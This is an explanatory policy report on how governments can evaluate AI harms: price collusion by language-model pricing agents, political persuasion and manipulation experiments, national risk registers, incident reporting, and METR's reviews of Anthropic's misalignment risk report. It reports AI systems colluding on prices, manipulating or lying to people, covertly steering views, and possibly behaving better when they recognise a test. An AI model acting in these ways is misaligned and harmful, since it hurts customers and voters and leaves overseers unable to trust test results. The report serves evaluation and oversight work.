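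(27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 ÷ 11.46 = 0.43

The firms therefore captured 43% of the possible gain from collusion. Their average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price.

If both firms had charged the average price of 1.79 in every run, the same demand formula would have given each a profit of about 32.5 and an index of 0.89. The actual index was much lower, so prices must have differed widely between runs, between firms or over time.

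The index can also miss harm to customers. If firms charge far more than a monopolist would, they lose so many customers that their profits fall, which lowers the index. In Lee's experiment, firms in markets run entirely by a small GPT model captured none of the monopoly gain, even though their prices drifted above the monopoly level. An evaluator who reported only the index would have called those markets competitive, so evaluators should report prices too.

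### Whether the prompts and the simple market explain the results

The wording of the prompt affected prices in the original experiment, but both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Critics can object that a researcher can get almost any price by rewording the prompt, and that real markets have more sellers, different software and changing costs. Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a future price war less of a deterrent, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. Random changes in demand and products of unequal quality did not remove the effect either.

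A company would also choose its prompt deliberately. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automatically revised prompts over several rounds to increase profit. The revised prompts made tacit collusion more stable, and the effect carried over to new settings. A seller that keeps whichever prompt earns the most could therefore end up colluding without intending to.

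It is less clear whether a prompt can prevent collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that agents responded to an explicit instruction not to collude. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. A regulator shouldn't accept such an instruction as a safeguard until someone has tested it in the product concerned.

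Keppo and colleagues also made their market less uniform, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents that value long-run profit | 22% |
| One values long-run profit, the other immediate profit | 10% |
| One has less data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| One large and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents that value long-run profit | 36% |
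| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

These results partly support the objection. Differences in aims or data weakened collusion, and having five sellers nearly eliminated it. But a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

Lee found much stronger collusion with four sellers, even though a seller could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 while the others kept theirs. The collusion index was 0.79 in markets where all four sellers used Claude and 0.72 where all four used Gemini. It was only 0.24 with DeepSeek, so the choice of model may explain some of the disagreement with Keppo and colleagues. Among markets that mixed models, only those in which each of the four sellers used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

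The way a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, reproduced the high prices, including in a market where the products were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer. Prices fell most when they hid the competitor's prices or gave the agent a summary of past rounds instead of the full record. They ran each variation only five times and results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

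S. 2938 requires an estimate "for a given advanced AI system". That makes more sense for harm to competition than for job losses, because models differ and the behaviour appears within the test. But the same model could pass in one pricing product and fail in another, so evaluators have to test the whole system. The bill's computing threshold, which would exclude face-matching software, might exclude many pricing agents too. Lee used each provider's cheapest model, which a shop that changes thousands of prices a day might choose.

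### Evidence from real prices

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported that in places with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. If the software simply helped a station understand its customers, a single adopter should have gained too, so the pattern fits weaker competition better.

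A 28% rise in margins is a much smaller percentage rise in price. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, it would add about 3 cents. The software was also not a language model, and petrol suits tacit collusion unusually well because the product is uniform and every station can see its neighbours' prices.

Broader data are harder to interpret. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that when the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rises by one percentage point, its markups grow by about 0.3%. Firms could achieve higher markups without colluding, by cutting costs or tailoring prices better to each customer. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, found no significant link between firms' use of non-generative AI and their market power.

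For language models, the evidence still comes almost entirely from simulations. Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too recent to have produced much public data. Regulators could prepare by requiring large sellers to report which pricing product they use and when they started using it. The German study had to guess these dates. With the reported dates, regulators could compare prices before and after adoption, and between markets where one seller uses the product and markets where all sellers do.

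## Testing for manipulation of the public

Governments disagree more sharply about manipulation of the public than about most other harms. S. 2938 counts a model's deception of its own operators as an adverse AI incident, but not its deception of voters. In an executive order of 20 January 2025, President Trump accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for censorship, and in his AI Action Plan he later told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework. China bans particular messages, while the EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to assess harmful manipulation, as CSET explains.

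The American objection is that an official who can label a claim as misinformation can also suppress it. This is a serious problem for any test in which a government decides whether a contested political claim is true. It matters less for a test of how a model influences people, because a chatbot can manipulate someone into believing a true claim as well as a false one.

### How manipulation differs from persuasion

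The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats *persuasion* as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. *Manipulation* is persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting facts or inventing a deadline. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

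Attempting to manipulate someone wrongs them even if the attempt fails, which Akbulut and colleagues call *process harm*. If the attempt succeeds, it may also leave the person worse off, which they call *outcome harm*. The EU AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, so an evaluator can't establish a breach just by counting manipulative sentences.

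Manipulation is hard to test for separately from legitimate influence because the resulting change of opinion looks the same. Suppose a chatbot talks someone out of supporting a new reservoir by giving accurate figures for its cost and never mentioning last year's drought. Every claim would pass a fact-check, but the person might feel cheated on learning what the chatbot left out. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to separate the two. Companies that signed the EU code are still working on this problem too, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where they discussed how to identify harmful scenarios.

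### The standard experiment

Most studies therefore measure persuasion and look for signs of manipulation separately. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some of them to talk with a model that has instructions to change their minds, and the rest to a control group. Then they ask everyone again:

effect = average agreement after the conversation − average agreement in the control group

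A good study repeats the question weeks later, to see how much of the effect lasts, and checks the claims the model made.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest such study, and several of its authors work at AISI. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, the model moved opinion by 9.4 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original effect.

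As in a weapons trial, the measured effect depends on the baseline. The 9.4 points are relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message written by a model moved opinion by about 7 points, so talking to the model added only about 3 to 3.6. A campaign that already sends out well-written leaflets would gain much less than 9.4 points from a chatbot, provided that people read the leaflets.

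Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
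| Information about the person | +0.4 |

The small gain from personal information is surprising, since much of the public debate concerns messages tailored to each voter. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. The more checkable claims a model made in a conversation, the more people's opinions shifted.

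A model that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have an effect of 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average version.

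The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. If the falsehoods are a by-product, a developer could make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive, and a fact-check alone would be a poor test of a model's influence.

The reward for picking good replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Yet training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations in S. 2938 and less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so neither computing threshold would require it to be tested.

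### Newer tests of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation itself. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. A second group talked to a model that had the same goal but was not told to use these tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone. The control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a $3 bonus. The study used fictitious charities and supplements because tricking people into real harm would be unethical.

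In the policy conversations, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model. But the two models changed opinions by about the same amount, and both changed them more than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion but may not have caused them. Counting manipulative tactics is easy to automate, but an evaluator can't use the count to predict how many people a model will sway, so process harm and outcome harm need separate tests.

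Results from one subject or country also didn't carry over to others. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, perhaps partly because the health cards were unusually convincing. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A government that relies on a developer's results from American participants may learn little about how the model affects its own citizens.

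Another way to separate manipulation from persuasion is to have a model argue for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially, as well as lower it. Participants whose model promoted the theory trusted AI more afterwards than those whose model debunked it, so asking users whether a chatbot misled them is not a reliable test.

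Safeguards did help. Models told to give only accurate information were far less effective at spreading conspiracy theories, one model (GPT-5.2) almost always refused to promote them, and later corrections reversed the damage. As in weapons tests, evaluators should test the model both with and without its safeguards.

AISI has also compared models with professional persuaders, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that, across nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and expert canvassers did, and persuaded people to give more real money to charity. Comparing models with experts is a stricter test than comparing them with no conversation at all. But the canvassers had to type, and many of them may be more persuasive in person.

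### From one conversation to an electorate

A model that can change one person's mind in a paid study may still hardly affect an election. The simplest calculation is:

change in the total = share of voters reached × change among those reached

If a campaign's chatbot reaches 1% of voters and wins over 9% of those it reaches, support for the campaign rises by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 percentage points. In an electorate of a million, that is 900 people. If only 40% of the effect remains a month later, on polling day, that number falls to 360. An opposing campaign with a similar chatbot could cancel out most of those.

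The 9 in this calculation is also on the high side. Hackenburg and colleagues measured points on a scale of agreement, and someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees. How many people change sides depends on how many start near the middle, and more people do on obscure policies than in a contest between two famous candidates.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Survey experiments can't measure what share of voters AI persuasion reaches, because they pay people to talk with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, designed a field experiment to measure that share. They had in mind cases like Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

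The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

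| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert version rarely delivered its message. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. The mentions were usually short asides. Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the message was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

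People rarely raise politics with a chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, during the midterm campaign. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

Evidence from real campaigns also suggests that the effects are small. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect they found to the effect of campaign advertisements on how people rate candidates, which earlier research also found to be small. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little sign that people shared the content widely. They also report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. Tadepalli concludes that the persuasive power models show in studies has not appeared in the real world.

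That conclusion is a little too strong. Chatbot conversations, unlike social media posts, are private, so nobody outside the company can count how many opinions they changed. Campaigns are also only starting to use the method that works best in experiments. Before the November midterms, some were trying out AI systems that exchange text messages with voters, occasionally to persuade them (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The evidence so far gives good reason to doubt that AI has swung a national election, but less reason to doubt that it could swing the next one.

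### When a small effect could matter

Some elections are close enough for a tiny shift to decide them. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. If a campaign had reached 1% of those voters, won over 9% of the people it reached and kept 40% of those converts until polling day, it would have switched about 2,160 votes. Each switch changes the margin by two, so the margin would have moved by about eight times Bush's lead. However, the campaign would have had to know in advance where to concentrate its effort, and its opponents would have had the same incentive.

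Constant use is a more worrying possibility than targeting, which added little in the experiments. The 1-point change in the covert test is an average over everyone who used the chatbot, including those who never saw the message. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. If all those chatbots leaned the same way and the 1-point estimate held, the total would move by 0.5 points, over five times as much as in the 1% example. But the estimate is compatible with no effect, and no single company has all the users. The effect didn't grow over the eight weeks, and people who had more of the covert conversations were no more persuaded. The effect would probably be smaller on a subject where most people have firm views.

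Other features of the experiment could have led it to underestimate the effect. The participants knew they were in a study, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the model to persuade. A company that tried harder to persuade people could get larger effects, but more people would notice. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

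Chatbots can also affect a vote without persuading anyone. McQue found that chatbots got facts about voting wrong, and someone who believes a wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote. These errors are much easier to test for than manipulation. An election authority can ask each major chatbot the same few hundred questions about deadlines, polling places and identification, in every language its voters use, and compare the answers with its own records.

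To detect covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that would reveal when a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same questions. Auditors could run a fixed set of everyday requests each week, most of them unrelated to politics, and look for sudden changes. They would not have to decide which political claims are true, so the test should be easier to defend in the United States than one that grades content. The test would miss a chatbot that varies its arguments based on what it knows about each user, unless the auditors also maintain test accounts with long and varied histories.

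## Combining the results into a national judgement

A full set of evaluations might produce a success rate on a cyber range, a fall in graduate hiring, an error rate for face recognition and a change of opinion on a 100-point scale. These results have no common unit, but a government still has to decide which harm deserves money and attention first. Many governments already compare floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks in a *national risk register*, a list that scores different dangers on the same scales.

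### How a risk register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks. Officials assess each one in the same way:

1. They describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes.
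2. They estimate the chance that it happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two if it is a deliberate attack.
3. They assess the harm in seven dimensions: human welfare (including deaths), essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment.
4. They give the scenario one impact score, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).
5. Outside experts challenge the scores, and officials plot the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

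The likelihood score is 1 for a chance below 0.2%, 2 for 0.2–1%, 3 for 1–5%, 4 for 5–25% and 5 for anything higher. For attacks, officials combine the attackers' intent, their capability and their targets' vulnerability, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition. A cyber range test is evidence about capability, and about vulnerability if the range resembles real networks, but not about intent.

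The 2026 register adds a cyberattack on water infrastructure, in which destructive malware leaves a company unable to see or control its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Risks with the same score can differ a lot in likelihood, since a 6% chance and a 24% chance both score 4. The two time periods also make attacks look less frequent than they are. A 10% chance scores 4 over either period, but it is about 5.1% a year over two years and about 2.1% a year over five. Anyone who uses the grid to set budgets should first convert the likelihoods to the same period.

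### Where AI appears in the register

AI has no position of its own on the grid. The British government distinguishes *acute* risks, which are sudden events such as a fire or an attack, from *chronic* risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. It counts AI as chronic. AI affects the grid indirectly, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse, for instance how AI speeds up cyberattacks.

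The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers AI alongside 25 other chronic risks, including disinformation and the dominance of global technology companies. It gives none of them a likelihood or impact score, arguing that conventional probability estimates work less well for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. The chapter on AI says the extent of job displacement is uncertain and notes that automation could reduce income tax revenue. But its three examples of mitigation are AISI, a health service AI laboratory and an AI security research laboratory, none of which would help someone who loses a job. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the technology ministry also keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control.

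Without a score, however, officials would find it hard to compare a weakening labour market with a flood when departments compete for money. They could get round this by rewriting the slow harm as a dated event, such as "by 2031, AI has deprived at least 300,000 people of an entry-level job". Forecasters could estimate the probability of that event, and statisticians could later check whether it had happened, although they would still need a baseline.

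### Two harms and several rankings

The figures in this comparison are invented. In one scenario, attackers use AI to shut down a regional power grid in winter. In the other, employers gradually stop hiring for entry-level work, and 300,000 people each lose £10,000 a year for two years.

| Measure | Grid attack | Loss of entry-level jobs | Worse on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 5% | 60% | Jobs |
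| Deaths if it happens | 150 | None counted | Attack |
| People affected if it happens | 2 million, for 10 days | 300,000, for two years | Attack |
| Days of hardship if it happens | 20 million | 219 million | Jobs |
| Cost if it happens | £900 million | £6 billion | Jobs |
| Expected number of people affected | 100,000 | 180,000 | Jobs |
| Expected cost | £45 million | £3.6 billion | Jobs |

A minister who wants to prevent deaths would protect the grid first, while one who wants to reduce expected cost would start with jobs, where the expected cost is 80 times higher. Even ranking the two by the number of people affected gives opposite answers, depending on whether the count accounts for probability and how long people suffer.

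If the government includes the deaths and values each life at £2 million, the attack's expected cost rises only to £60 million, which is still the lower of the two. The government would have to value each life at about £474 million for the two expected costs to be equal. Few people would defend that figure, but many would still want the government to prevent the attack first, because they think sudden mass death is worse than its monetary value reflects.

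The cost of the job losses also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Some or all of the £6 billion in lost wages may go to customers as lower prices or to shareholders as profit. A treasury that counts everyone's might put the net cost near zero, while a labour ministry would count the full £6 billion.

On the British grid, the attack would score 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood, because a 5% chance over five years is about 2% over two years. The job losses would score 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, if each step on the cost scale is a tenfold increase. They would score higher than the attack on both, but they would not appear on the grid because they are a chronic risk.

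Evaluators can supply the figures in such a table, but they have no special authority to choose which row determines spending. That choice is political, and the government should publish it along with the ranking.

### How different kinds of evidence correct one another

Most of the probabilities in a national assessment come from expert judgement, and officials should revise them as incidents and statistics come in. Suppose that officials think the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack closing a major hospital is either 2% or 20%, and consider both equally likely. Their average estimate is 11%. Then five years pass without such an attack:

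P(no attack in five years, if the yearly chance is 2%) = 0.98⁵ = 0.90

P(no attack in five years, if the yearly chance is 20%) = 0.80⁵ = 0.33

P(the yearly chance is 20%, given five quiet years) = 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.90) = 27%

The average estimate falls to 6.8%. But if attackers had capable AI tools in just one of those years, only that year is good evidence about the current danger, and the estimate falls less, to about 10%. Range tests can help officials decide which years to count because they show roughly when models became able to carry out such an attack.

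Evidence from real use can also correct conclusions drawn from tests. Experiments with paid participants found that chatbots are persuasive, but records of ordinary conversations showed that people rarely discuss elections with them. Incident reports can reveal an attack method that testers never tried. National statistics can show that an occupation with high exposure scores is still growing. A government can check its forecasters by also asking them to predict things it will know within a year, such as the number of reported attacks on water companies.

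Agreement between sources is weaker support for a judgement when the sources rely on the same evidence. If ten experts all base their forecasts on the same AISI range test, an official has ten interpretations of a single piece of evidence.

### What developers have to report

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

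- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the Code of Practice, the first report is due within two days for harm to infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty to report to national regulators when the rules for those systems take effect.

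California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

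S. 2938 uses the term "adverse AI incident" but sets no deadline for reporting an incident that has already happened. Among the federal proposals, the Hawley-Warner bill on AI-related layoffs comes closest to requiring reports of a diffuse harm.

None of the reporting duties in force would lead anyone to report the 300,000 missing jobs. A graduate can't report a vacancy that an employer never advertised, and the developer may not know that the employer used its model. Discrimination is more likely to be reported, because the EU definition includes breaches of fundamental rights, but someone first has to notice a pattern across many rejections that each seem plausible.

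Public incident databases have the same weakness, and those run by the OECD and the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, also rely mainly on media reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) says the incidents they collect are probably a small fraction of the total. A rise in the count may therefore reflect more harm or just more journalists covering AI.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents such databases miss from the overlap between them. If one lists 200 incidents, another lists 150 and 60 appear in both, the second contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500. This assumes that an incident's appearance in one database doesn't make it more or less likely to appear in the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more than this assumption implies,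 so the true total would be higher than the estimate. The method also can't count harms that neither database could record.

Croxton and colleagues propose a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. They model it partly on the confidential system through which US aviation staff report safety problems. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as actual harm, and would let people keep their names confidential outside the hub. That could reveal near misses that companies now don't disclose.

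### Thresholds for action

Few harm categories have a threshold that triggers action, and different people set each one:

| Harm category | Threshold | Who sets it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Capability levels in developers' own risk frameworks | The developer | Stronger safeguards |
| Hacking | A capability level under Executive Order 14409, which the government has not published | Federal agencies | The developer may offer the government early access |
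| Civil liberties | Levels I to IV in Canada's impact assessment | Canadian government | From level III, a person makes the final decision |
| Competition | For US mergers, an HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 | US antitrust authorities | The authorities presume that the merger is illegal |
| Infrastructure, jobs and manipulation | No numerical threshold for AI in the main frameworks | Nobody | Nothing automatic |

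The table omits the computing thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because they apply before any testing.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that in conventional risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A change can be justified, for example when a test no longer distinguishes between models, but a regulator should ask for the results under both the old and the new threshold to see whether the change affected the verdict.

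A jobs threshold would make more sense as a trigger for public support than as a condition for releasing a model. For example, a government could decide in advance to expand training places if hiring of people under 25 in exposed occupations falls 10% behind other occupations for a year.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) was low as of 15 July 2026. It had rated this risk "very low" in February, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR then gave an outside opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

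Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A government that recorded only the "low" rating would miss the reason for it, which matters because a model's inability to do harm is reassuring only until its developer builds a more capable one.

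Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

For its next reviews, METR got far more access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with models that automate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which Anthropic had promised to monitor models more closely. A national report should state both findings, because a model can cross such a threshold while an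 outside reviewer still considers the overall risk low.

The extra access made METR's conclusions harder for others to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see which evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it.

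### How a reassuring judgement can go wrong

Old or easy tests are the most common problem. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become *saturated*, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. METR's first review of the August report came three months after the date the report covers, which is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

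Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, software that detects dangerous requests, had not fully worked for eleven months. Its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons had relied on that safeguard, so Anthropic revised the rating for the worse.

Models may also behave better in tests than in use, which Anthropic's report lists among its limitations. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test, recognises the test 80% of the time and always refuses when it does. When it doesn't recognise the test, it refuses only 95% of requests, because 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 95% = 99%. Its failure rate in use could therefore be 5%, five times the measured rate. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine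 human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

Who chooses the evaluator also matters. Anthropic selected METR itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

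METR's criticisms are some evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May it had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version (METR 2026, original and updated reviews). But unlike a bank supervisor, an evaluator that depends on a developer's permission can lose access after one harsh report. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the reporting proposal by Croxton and colleagues, has since suggested a clearinghouse that would neutrally assign auditors to audits. Developers would then no longer choose their auditors, but the auditors would still need a legal right to the evidence.

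The last source of error is a category that nobody measured. Anthropic's report covers catastrophic risks, not job losses, so its low ratings are not evidence that job losses will be low. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence does not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions about jobs. If an official leaves such a category blank when adding up national risk, it counts as zero in the total, when a wide range would be more accurate.

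### Questions for reading a government evaluation report

- Which versions of which models did the evaluators test, and has a more capable one come out since?
- Who chose and paid the evaluators, and could the developer veto or redact their findings?
- What was the baseline?
- How large a harm could the tests have missed, given the number of trials or participants?
- Were the safeguards on or off, and did anyone check whether the model recognised the test?
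- Does "low risk" come with a scenario, a percentage and a period of time?
- Does the reassurance rest on what the model cannot do, or on safeguards that might fail?
- Who set the threshold, was it before the results came in, and what has to happen if a model crosses it?
- Would the ranking of harms change if it used deaths, expected cost or the number of people affected?
- Which harms did nobody test?
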